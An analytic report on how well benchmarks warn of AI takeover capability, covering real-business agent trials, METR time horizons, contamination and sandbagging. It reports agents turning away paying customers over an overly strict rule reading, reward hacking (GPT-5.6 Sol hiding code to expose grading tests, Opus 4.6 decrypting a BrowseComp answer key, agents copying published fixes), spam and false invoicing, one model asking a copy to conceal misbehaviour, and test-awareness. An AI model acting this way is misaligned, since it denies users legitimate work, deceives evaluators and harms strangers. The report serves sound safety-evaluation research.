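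### When the customers are real

Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* tested models in the real economy instead of a simulation. Three models each started five businesses, with $1,000 for each and no human help allowed. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that the businesses opened on 30 November and had bank accounts, card payments, websites and email. The rules banned cold outreach and required delivery within 24 hours.

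All 15 businesses lost money, so a program that did nothing would presumably have done better than any of the three models. GPT-6.2 Astra had the smallest average loss, $89 per business, but made no sales. It spent little on advertising and interpreted the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales, mostly funeral programmes and energy-code reports for builders, but its advertising costs led to an average loss of $203. Gemini 4 Neon made one sale and lost an average of $256.

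The ranking is therefore weak evidence of business skill. There was no human comparison, and many new companies earn nothing in their first 77 hours. Fable's sales rate is more informative, since only 1.7% of the people who clicked on its advertisements bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. Fable was also the weakest of the November models in the table above, yet it sold far more than the others here, so in this small sample, success with simulated customers did not predict success with real ones.

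Restraint explains some of the losses. Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf, and Fable would not enter a false birth date on a form. A system attempting a takeover would not hold back in these ways, so its limits might be quite different.

But agents that behaved less ethically have also failed. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes an experiment in which seven leading models each got $300, an unlocked computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. None earned anything, and most chose to spend the majority of their time asleep. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 email addresses of job seekers and sent so much spam that one recipient complained in public. Qwen 3.8, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, sent so many messages that its email providers blocked it. It then billed strangers $12,431 for work it had not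 done, but Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices.

People can also exploit an agent's willingness to make deals. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) describes how *Wall Street Journal* reporters persuaded an AI-run vending machine to give away all its stock, which bankrupted it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, has also said that agents do worse in messy settings than on benchmarks.

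Making money is one of the familiar steps in the Sable scenario and requires little novel planning, so a lack of precedent cannot explain the failures with real customers. The failures suggest that people and institutions are a separate obstacle because they compare notes, change their defences and often ignore offers. A simulated supplier can cheat or go bankrupt, but it doesn't warn other suppliers about a customer who lies. Success in these simulations is therefore weak evidence that a model could outmanoeuvre a government or a bank. The real-world losses are only modest reassurance, though, because the trials lasted about three days, and theft or extortion might earn far more than selling funeral programmes.

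## METR's time horizon: how long a task an agent can finish

METR's time horizon is the task length, in human expert working time, at which METR predicts a model will succeed half the time. It is a more systematic measure of whether an agent could finish a long project than keeping a business open for three days, which is little evidence of that ability. The leading models' time horizons rose from about one hour to about five during 2025 and had reached the top of METR's scale by the spring of 2026. METR has also used time horizons to judge how close models are to abilities that would make a takeover plausible.

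### Timing the experts and fitting the curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measured time horizons in the first half of 2026.

1. Collect tasks. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Each is self-contained and has a clear criterion of success that a program can check.
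2. Time people on them. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and asks them to work as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the models. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If three people take one, two and four hours, the length is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, which is two hours.
3. Run the model. METR puts it in a harness with tools and gives it six independent attempts at each task. Reviewers look for cheating, which normally counts as failure.
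4. Fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task.
5. Find the lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%. These are the 50% and 80% time horizons.

The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length. If t is the length of a task and h is the model's 50% horizon, the predicted chance of success is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β),

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction is 1/2 whatever β is. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives an 80% horizon of h / 4^(1/β).

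Take a model with a 50% horizon of two hours and a β of 1.

| Task length for a human expert | t / h | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1/8 | 89% |
| 30 minutes | 1/4 | 80% |
| 2 hours | 1 | 50% |
| 8 hours | 4 | 20% |
| 40 hours | 20 | 5% |

If a model has a 50% horizon of 2 hours and its success curve has a slope (β) of 1, its 80% horizon is 30 minutes, a quarter as long. Real curves are a little flatter. In August 2025, METR estimated GPT-5's horizons at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 26 minutes for 80%, which corresponds to a β of about 0.83.

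Succeeding half the time is a low standard for a plan that allows only one attempt. With a β of 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon would have an 80% horizon of four hours and a 99% horizon of just under ten minutes. The 99% figure is only an illustration, since METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

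The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can finish, expressed in human working time, though people often take it to be how long the agent can run by itself. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent that worked five times as fast as an expert would finish a 40-hour task in eight hours. This speed would make a sudden takeover harder to catch, because defenders might have only a day to notice a plan that would take a person a week.

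An agent can also run for a long time without doing a long task. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because people could divide the problems among themselves. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

An agent with a two-hour horizon may have much more or less than a 50% chance of finishing a particular two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so something other than length decided most of these outcomes.

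### Reaching the top of the scale

GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and GPT-4, from 2023, had a horizon of about three and a half minutes. The table gives METR's later estimates and the month it first published one for each model.

| First published | Model | 50% horizon, hours | 95% interval, hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3 | 2.0 | 1.2 to 3.4 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 3.6 | 2.0 to 8.0 |
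| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 | 2.8 to 12.2 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 | 5.3 to 66 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, early version | at least 16 | 8.5 to 55 |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |

GPT-5's figure here is higher than METR's August 2025 estimate of 2 hours 17 minutes because METR changed the tasks. In January 2026, METR enlarged the set from 170 to 228 tasks in *Time Horizon 1.1*, and GPT-5's estimate rose by 55%. The first three rows use the larger set.

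METR tested Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, in March 2026. When it added the result to its page in May, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the times for the rest. The rules for the human testers probably contributed to this shortage. According to a review on the blog emptysqua.re, a person who had not finished after eight hours failed the task.

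The shortage of long tasks also explains the wide intervals. If a model solves nearly every task, the point where its success falls to 50% lies beyond most of the data, and a few results can move it a long way. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that she didn't take Opus 4.6's figure of 12 hours literally because the test was nearly saturated.

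GPT-5.6 Sol created a different problem, because METR (2026) caught it cheating more often than any other public model tested in the same harness. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting the cheating attempts as failures gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, and leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considers none of these figures robust, but it judged from other evidence that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

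Calling the attempts failures makes sense for someone who wants working software. It is less clearly right for assessing takeover risk, because Sol's tricks did achieve its goal, as GPT-6 Astra's card did in the board game. But the tricks are well known in computer security, so they don't show much about planning in new situations.

Outside statisticians have found weaknesses in METR's scale. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. A systematic error as large as the normal variation between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of 16 hours could really be anywhere from 7 to 37 hours. However, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

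Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for models rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes people. Across 228 tasks and 26 models, tasks that took people two minutes were nearly as hard for the models as tasks that took 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases, so some of the early growth in the horizon looks less impressive. Beyond 30 minutes, where the horizons of all the recent models lie, Fithian found the relationship close to what METR assumes.

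The growth rate also depends on the starting date. Using the tasks introduced in January 2026, METR found that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. The last figure is based on few models, but the estimates show no sign of a slowdown.

### Two precursors of takeover

METR connected the time horizon to takeover in its reports on GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, models OpenAI released in August and November 2025. Takeover seemed too remote to test for, so METR chose two precursor capabilities that would make takeover much more plausible.

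Automated AI research means AI systems making researchers more than ten times as fast, or otherwise setting off a rapid rise in AI capability. Rogue replication means AI systems obtaining and keeping the computers and money they need to run independently of people, and avoiding shutdown. METR reasoned that if models were far from being able to do either, the risk of takeover was probably low.

METR measured a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, then estimated how long the horizon of OpenAI's models might become in the next six months. It resampled its data many times, each time calculating a plausible current horizon and growth rate and projecting the horizon forward at that rate. It added 60 days of growth in case OpenAI already had a better model in-house. METR took the 97.5th percentile of these projections, which was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. Most other reasonable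 methods gave less than 20 hours.

METR judged that even a 20-hour horizon would not be enough for either precursor. A tenfold speed-up of research leaves almost no time for human checking. It is impossible if people spend more than a tenth of the original time reviewing the AI's code, and METR thought that careful review would often take longer than that. Rogue replication would have to succeed against police and fraud investigators, which requires much more reliability than a 50% horizon implies. METR also allowed for the gap between its tests and real settings, noting that models able to solve hour-long programming problems had made disastrous mistakes in running a vending machine.

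It concluded that the risk of takeover from OpenAI's agents over the following six months was very low if the trend held. It acknowledged that AI systems might contribute to a takeover in other ways, such as by sabotaging work inside AI companies.

METR meant its extrapolation to be aggressive, but within five months it had turned out about right. Mythos Preview's horizon of at least 16 hours in March 2026 was already above the 13 hours 25 minutes that METR had projected as a worst case for April. Part of the difference comes from the new tasks, which raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and for Opus 4.5 by 11%. Raising the projection by the same percentages gives about 15 to 21 hours. The comparison is also inexact because METR was forecasting OpenAI's models, and Mythos Preview came from Anthropic. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, but by early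 March she thought it much too conservative.

### From 16 hours to 40

People commonly trace a warning level of about 40 hours, a full working week, to METR's report on GPT-5, where it was a first guess. The report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max doesn't give that figure and only places the dangerous level above 20 hours. Forty hours is therefore provisional, but whether or not it is a sensible threshold, it can show how much lead time the measure might give.

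An increase from 16 hours to 40 is a factor of 2.5, or log₂(2.5) ≈ 1.3 doublings. That would take about five months at one doubling every four months, the faster of the two rates in METR's original paper, or about nine months at the long-run rate of one doubling every seven months.

| Mythos Preview's true horizon in March 2026 | Doublings to 40 hours | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
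|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours (bottom of the interval) | 2.2 | December 2026 | July 2027 |
| 16 hours | 1.3 | August 2026 | December 2026 |
| 55 hours (top of the interval) | none | already past | already past |

These dates are extrapolations from a single uncertain measurement. If the middle row is right, the leading models reached 40 hours in late summer or are reaching it about now. Uncertainty about where models stood in March matters at least as much as uncertainty about how fast they are improving. METR's measure gives poor warning because it can't distinguish a model 16 months short of the warning level from one already past it, and it became this imprecise just as models approached that level.

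### Longer tasks and a faster pace

METR said in its February 2026 progress report that it needed much longer tasks, and it published results from some in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and some that are more open-ended. The 16-hour notice therefore applies to METR's earlier tasks and doesn't show the limit of what METR can measure now.

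Some abilities continued to improve exponentially on work that a program can check. Models did much worse on work where success depends on judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The failure to design a useful test is the METR result that bears most directly on novel planning. Nobody can list in advance everything that makes a test informative, so the designer has to work out what the researchers don't yet know and how to find it out. The cook with strange guests and an unstated goal faces a similar problem. The result would be easier to interpret alongside a comparable figure for human proposals, since researchers presumably reject many of their colleagues' ideas too.

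In the same month, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which gives evidence on the first of METR's two precursors. A small team spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

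The main evidence that Anthropic is improving its models faster is its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate of 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how well it supports the conclusion.

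A doubled pace of progress is still far short of METR's first precursor, which requires researchers to work ten times as fast. The two measures aren't directly comparable, because progress also depends on computing power and on how long experiments take. But any acceleration shortens the lead time. If the time horizon sped up by the same factor as Anthropic's index, a doubling time of four months would fall to about two, and going from 16 hours to 40 would take less than three months instead of five.

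Unreleased models shorten the warning time further, because anyone who relies on tests of released models will see the warning sign late. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic made one jump and otherwise kept to its old pace. The steady acceleration appears once the internal models are included.

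Even an assessment from the inside can be late. Anthropic has a safety threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed this early warning threshold. Cotra (2026), writing for herself a day later in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read the evidence as showing that Anthropic was past it. Earlier that week, the company had said in a securities filing only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's review came nearly four months after mid-July, which is most of the lead time in the faster extrapolation above.

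METR no longer relies mainly on task length. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that developers also share evidence of how much AI is speeding up their research, how their agents misbehave, and whether those agents could do serious harm without being caught.

### Long tasks and new ones

A task can be long because it has many familiar steps or because the agent has to invent a method, and the time horizon doesn't separate the two. METR's tasks include some of both. In one, the agent builds an expert player for a board game that METR made up. In another, it restores a small language model whose table linking words to their internal codes has been shuffled. An agent is unlikely to have met either problem in this exact form, and it must try things, interpret the results and change its plan. Success on such tasks is some evidence against the view that models only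 replay what they have learned.

But most of the methods for such work are well known. Programmers have written code to play hundreds of board games, and a model trained on that code can apply the same techniques to a new game. The instructions also state the goal, and within an attempt the agent can usually run its program, see it fail and try again. On the cook's scale, most of the tasks are new instances of known problems, and a few have new rules.

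In METR's tests, GPT-5 always succeeded at some tasks and always failed at others of similar length. A better test would be to sort such tasks by how closely they resemble public code and check whether the failures cluster among the unfamiliar ones, as Kambhampati's theory of approximate retrieval predicts. If familiarity made little difference, a rising time horizon would be much stronger evidence of novel planning than it is now.

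Epoch AI found the recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, and warns that progress may not have sped up elsewhere. Developers can train models most easily in these two fields, because a computer can check the answers and a model can therefore practise on a huge number of problems. In other work, METR found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic test grades their work.

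*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that this gap is enormous. It compares projections of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own research. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A projected ten hours would correspond to about 18 minutes of real work at OpenAI. Because METR had not measured all the models, Naam estimated horizons from other benchmarks, and part of the gap may come from that conversion. METR also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, which is consistent with the direction of the gap.

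METR's time horizon tests long duration better than it tests the other four demands that a sudden takeover would make on a planner. It tests duration only partly, because the tasks take a person hours or days and a takeover might take months. The agents also face no opponents who change their defences in response, a limitation METR noted when it discounted its results for rogue replication.

It is unclear how long a time horizon a takeover would need. The work in the Sable scenario might total thousands of hours, but much of it isn't one long task by METR's definition, because a system could divide it among many copies of itself. Each copy might need a horizon of only a few hours to break into a computer or run a fraud. But the system couldn't divide up the work of deciding which pieces are necessary, what order to do them in, and how to respond when governments react unexpectedly. These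 decisions require judgement, which is where models did worst in METR's November tests.

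## How contamination and test conditions distort the scores

Contamination can make a model's score on a test of novel planning too high. The score can also be too low if testers give the model too little time, memory or software, and people may then miss a real danger. Most of the evidence about both errors comes from programming tests, which developers rely on heavily and auditors have studied closely, but the same faults can affect planning tests.

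### How new problems stop being new

The simplest form of contamination is a test problem or its answer appearing in the training data. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 bug reports from public software projects. The model has to write a fix for each, and hidden tests check the fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-5 questioned models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about each problem for 15 turns. For some problems, each model could reproduce the real fix or the exact wording of the problem. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a setting named "edit_only" that the problem description never mentioned, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the setting from a later version of the software.

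Training data can distort a score even if it doesn't contain the exact test problem. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the published training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for problems with different wording but the same underlying solution. They found at least one for 76% of the problems in a test based on CodeForces, a programming contest site, and for every problem in MBPP, a test of basic programming.

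Training on large numbers of generated problems can have a similar effect even if none of them matches a test problem. *Continual-ARC* (2026) reports an experiment with programs that generate endless variants of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. An open Qwen model solved 31 of 100 held-out puzzles in a simple setup without extra training. After training on generated puzzles, it solved 47 to 52. The held-out puzzles had different rules from the training puzzles, but the generators build all 400 rules in the collection from the same 160 basic operations.

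A model with internet access can also inflate its score by looking up the answer during the test, though this isn't strictly contamination because the model hadn't seen the answer before the test began. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* examined 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. In 63% of its successes, the model had found the published fix instead of working one out. When Jain's company, Cursor, cut off web access and removed the projects' histories, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor promotes its own private test, so it has an interest in this result, but it also reported a larger drop for its own model, Composer 2.5, from 74.7% to 54.0%.

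OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026) records a more elaborate case. While taking BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, the model worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. After a wider search for such cases, Anthropic lowered one of the model's BrowseComp results only slightly, from 86.81% to 86.57%.

Sometimes the harness supplies the answer. The organisers of Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, found this in three systems on their public rankings. OB-1 contained encrypted solutions. Pilot included each task's tests, which its developer said was an accident. ForgeCode starts by writing a file of instructions for itself, and in several runs this file included a solution from the internet. The organisers removed OB-1 and Pilot from the rankings and gave the affected ForgeCode runs a score of zero.

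Developers can also tune a system to a test's format without seeing its hidden problems. The benefit can be narrow. The Duke University harness greatly raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on one ARC-AGI-3 game but did not improve its score on another. *ARC-AGI-3* uses the term "domain-specific overfitting" for both harnesses that include strategies for its games and training on large numbers of similar games. Gemini 3's knowledge of the ARC colour code is a milder sign of such overfitting.

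On programming tests, deliberate shortcuts became more common as models improved, and then much rarer. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, audited 3,810 successful runs on five tests. On SWE-Bench Pro, they found shortcuts in 24% of the tasks that Claude Opus 4.7 passed, 73% for Claude Fable 5 and 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but 11% for Fable 5.1 and none for GPT-6 Astra. The task sets and internet settings differed, so the figures are only a rough guide to each model's tendency to cheat. Fable 5.1 also seems to have failed tasks that Fable 5 had passed by cheating, since it passed 13 fewer tasks and Fable 5 had cheated on 12 of those 13.

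### Correcting a score for contamination

Suppose a share c of a test's items is contaminated, and the model solves those at rate m and the clean ones at rate x. The observed score is

s = c·m + (1 − c)·x,

so the score on the clean items is

x = (s − c·m) / (1 − c).

If a model scores 60% on a test, 30% of the items are contaminated and the model solves 95% of those, then its score on the uncontaminated items is (0.60 − 0.30 × 0.95) / 0.70 = 45%. This result depends heavily on the share of contaminated items, which testers rarely know, and on the model's success rate on those items.

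| Assumed share contaminated | Clean score if the model solves 95% of contaminated items | Clean score if it solves 80% of them |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 60% |
| 10% | 56% | 58% |
| 20% | 51% | 55% |
| 30% | 45% | 51% |
| 40% | 37% | 47% |
| 50% | 25% | 40% |
| 60% | 8% | 30% |

The correction matters much less for scores near 100%. If a model scores 97% on a test where half the items are contaminated, and it solves all of those, it still solves 94% of the clean ones. Contamination of half the items therefore can't explain a near-perfect score, but contamination of the whole test could. If c is 100%, as it may be for PlanBench's small public problems, there are no clean items left and the formula can't be applied.

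In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave medical exam questions to Tongyi DeepResearch, an agent that searches the web. On one test, the agent came across the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions and got 97.5% of those right. Its overall score was 87.3%, so it got about 84% of the other questions right. If the two groups of questions were equally hard, the leaked answers raised its overall score by only about three points.

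Clean and contaminated test items are often not equally hard. Spiesberger and colleagues found that easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have equivalents in the training data. If the clean items are harder, a model's score on them is lower than the score an uncontaminated model would have got on the whole test.

Counting every leaked answer as a failure can make a score even less accurate. It would cut Opus 4.8's score on SWE-Bench Pro from 87.1% to about 32%, but the model scored 73.0% when Cursor blocked access to the answers. It had evidently looked up many fixes that it could have worked out itself.

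### Remedies and their gaps

Developers usually try to keep test items out of training data by searching for matching text. Spiesberger and colleagues found equivalents of test items in training data, then tried several companies' published methods on them. No single method removed more than 6.5% of these equivalents.

Private test items protect better against memorised answers than public ones. About 15% of METR's time-horizon tasks are public. When METR left them out, most models' 50% time horizons rose or fell by no more than 5–10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

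Nearly all of the fall came from a handful of AI research tasks that involve optimising something, and Opus 4.6 is unusually good at such work elsewhere too. Anthropic said it had not trained on METR's public tasks. METR suspects the fall is mainly due to the large effect a few tasks can have on the result. That seems plausible, but a fall that large also looks like contamination, and the comparison can't rule that out.

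Comparing scores on public and private problems also can't detect practice that helps with both. Chollet and colleagues warn that developers can overfit even a private test if it is too similar to the public problems. Freshly generated problems have the same weakness. The held-out puzzles in *Continual-ARC* were new to the model, but practice on other puzzles from the same generators raised its score by at least half.

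Disguising the names in a problem stops a model from relying on familiar words, but the model may still recognise the problem, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did with four of eight planning domains. Changing the rules is a stronger test, but it can make the problem harder for everyone, so a lower score doesn't prove that the model had memorised the original. Testers could check this by giving people both versions and comparing the drop in their scores with the drop in the model's.

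Problems written after a model's training cut-off cannot be in its training data, but they can closely resemble older ones. They also go out of date with each new model. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) mentions two programming tests, SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench, that continually collect new bug reports for this reason. Even a new problem offers little protection if the model can find a published answer on the web.

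To prevent such searches, testers can restrict what the model can reach. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* also describes another team's repair of SWE-Bench Pro. With the leaks blocked, 186 of one model's successes turned into failures, while only 15 failures turned into successes. If chance were the main cause, the two numbers would be much closer, so most of the 186 successes probably depended on leaked answers. But Luo and colleagues found that a patch could stop a recorded shortcut but leave the same protected information available elsewhere. They discovered this only by letting agents try the repaired task from scratch.

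Testers can also read the records of successful runs. The American standards agency NIST (2025) recommends using AI tools for this, since there are too many records for people to read. The records show whether a model searched for the answer, but they may not show whether it had memorized the answer.

### Training on invented worlds

Developers can generate puzzles, whole games and simulated businesses for models to practise on. Whether this is contamination depends on what a test is for. Chollet wants to measure how efficiently a system learns, so he has to discount skill that comes from heavy practice. For a warning of takeover, the source of the skill matters less than how far it carries over to new situations. Practice in many different environments will probably help a model in similar new ones, but it may not help in very different ones.

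Spiesberger and colleagues found that skill gained by practicing on near-copies of test items may not transfer to other tests. They trained Olmo 3 on close equivalents of half the items in MuSR, a reasoning test. Its accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves but did not improve on a related test based on detective stories. They call this "shallow generalization". However, Olmo 3 is a small model and the training was narrow. Its score on the detective stories was also close to what guessing would produce, so the test may have been too hard to show an improvement. Practice in thousands of varied worlds could teach more general habits.

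The games give mixed evidence on whether high scores come from practice on similar tasks. Two open models did well on ARC-AGI-2 and badly on ARC-AGI-3, as one would expect if practice on puzzles taught them mostly about puzzles. But leading models improved greatly within three months at Epoch AI's obscure board game, which developers are unlikely to have trained them for specifically.

A direct experiment would be to train a model on worlds built by one team and test it on worlds built by another team with different ideas and no shared code. If the gain disappeared as the worlds became less alike, high scores on tests of novelty would be mostly false alarms. If much of the gain remained, the practice would have produced a general ability to cope with new situations, which the tests are meant to detect.

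### Scores that are too low

A weak harness can hide a large part of what a model can do. The clearest example is GPT-6 Astra, which scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) reports that moving OpenAI models from Codex, the company's own harness, to Terminus-2 lowered their accuracy on Terminal-Bench by up to 29.9 percentage points. A larger budget closed the gap, so the models could do the tasks with Terminus-2 but needed longer. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* found a similar advantage for Codex, ranging from 4% for GPT-5.4 to 25% for GPT-5.

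The developer's own harness doesn't always give the highest score, though. METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would have a time horizon below one hour in the Codex harness, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's own.

Too small a token budget can distort the scores even more. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on hacking problems and used to limit them to 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit to 50 million tokens increased the leading models' 80% time horizon on these problems from about two hours to about 14. One simulated attack on a network would take an expert around 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first, and those tasks matter most for judging whether a model could carry out a long plan.

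The error from testing with a small token budget grows as models improve. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks and found that newer models usually reached higher scores with large budgets, solving harder tasks more reliably. AISI also found that the growth trend in its hacking horizon measure was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. So testers who keep a small budget will underestimate both how capable models are and how fast they are improving.

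A larger budget doesn't help on every test, and on one of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within the usual limit. AISI suggests that a larger budget helps most when an agent can check its own work. In the hacking tests, the models learned whether they had succeeded and could try again. A hacker usually knows whether a break-in has worked, but someone who lies to an official may not know whether the official believed the lie. Tests with small budgets therefore probably underestimate a model's ability more at the technical parts of a takeover than at the political parts.

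Broken tasks also lower scores. OpenAI examined 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Some of the hidden tests required a particular function name that was not in the problem description. If all 82 were unsolvable, a perfect model would score about 84% on the full set of 500, and the record at the time, 80.9%, would have been only about three points below the highest possible score. The 31 near-impossible problems that GPT-5.2 solved raised its score by about six points, so contamination hid part of the loss from broken tasks.

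OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, by OpenAI, estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken too. Some of these faults raise scores, because weak tests accept incomplete fixes. Buchanan and colleagues found defects in 28 of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks, and repairing them raised scores by up to 12 points. When METR dropped seven problematic tasks, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon rose by about 28%, to 3 hours 28 minutes.

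The most worrying possibility is that a model recognises a test and deliberately does badly, which researchers call sandbagging. There is good evidence that models recognise tests. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often understood that it was being tested. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment, and OpenAI told METR of incidents in which the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the model could often tell a test from real use without saying so. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal signs of this awareness, some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly.

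None of these cases shows sandbagging, in which a model deliberately fails a problem it could solve. Recognising a test can also raise the score, as the BrowseComp case shows. METR found no sign of sandbagging in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's reasoning, and METR's results were consistent with the model's scores elsewhere. But METR called this evidence weak and relied partly on assurances from OpenAI that it had not verified. A model that could plan a takeover would have the ability and a reason to hide its skill. Sandbagging is therefore the one cause of low scores that could become more likely as models get closer to that capability.

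### False alarms and missed warnings

The METR and AISI cases allow a rough comparison of how far each error shifts the timing of a warning. If contamination caused the whole difference between Claude Opus 4.6's horizons with and without METR's public tasks, it inflated the horizon by a factor of 1.67, or about 0.7 doublings. AISI's small budget lowered the horizon by a factor of seven, or about 2.8 doublings. With that budget, AISI had measured one doubling every 4.7 months. At this rate, contamination would make a warning three or four months early, and the small budget would make it 13 months late.

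These are single cases from different tests, and contamination can distort scores far more on a small public test than on METR's mostly private one. A missed warning may also be harder to correct than a false alarm. A false alarm might lead a company or government to delay useful systems or spend money on unnecessary security. Investigators can then test the model on new problems and correct the mistake, although repeated false alarms would make people less willing to act on a real one. People may discover a missed warning only when the model does something dangerous, and by then it may be too late.

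For an early warning, testers should require more evidence to trust a low score than a high one. If a high score may be contaminated, they should test again on new problems and take precautions in the meantime. A low score is reassuring only if the testers have checked that the tasks work, tried several harnesses and raised the budget until the score stopped improving. They also need some reason to believe that the model was trying.

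## Whether high scores show simulation or learned habits

A score records how often a model's plans worked, but two different processes could produce the same score. The model might predict where each possible action leads and choose the best one, or it might have learned so many general routines that one of them nearly always fits. Sceptics say that language models have only learned patterns, and that these are too weak to produce a plan without precedent, so it matters which process produced the high scores of 2026.

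### Two ways to arrive at a plan

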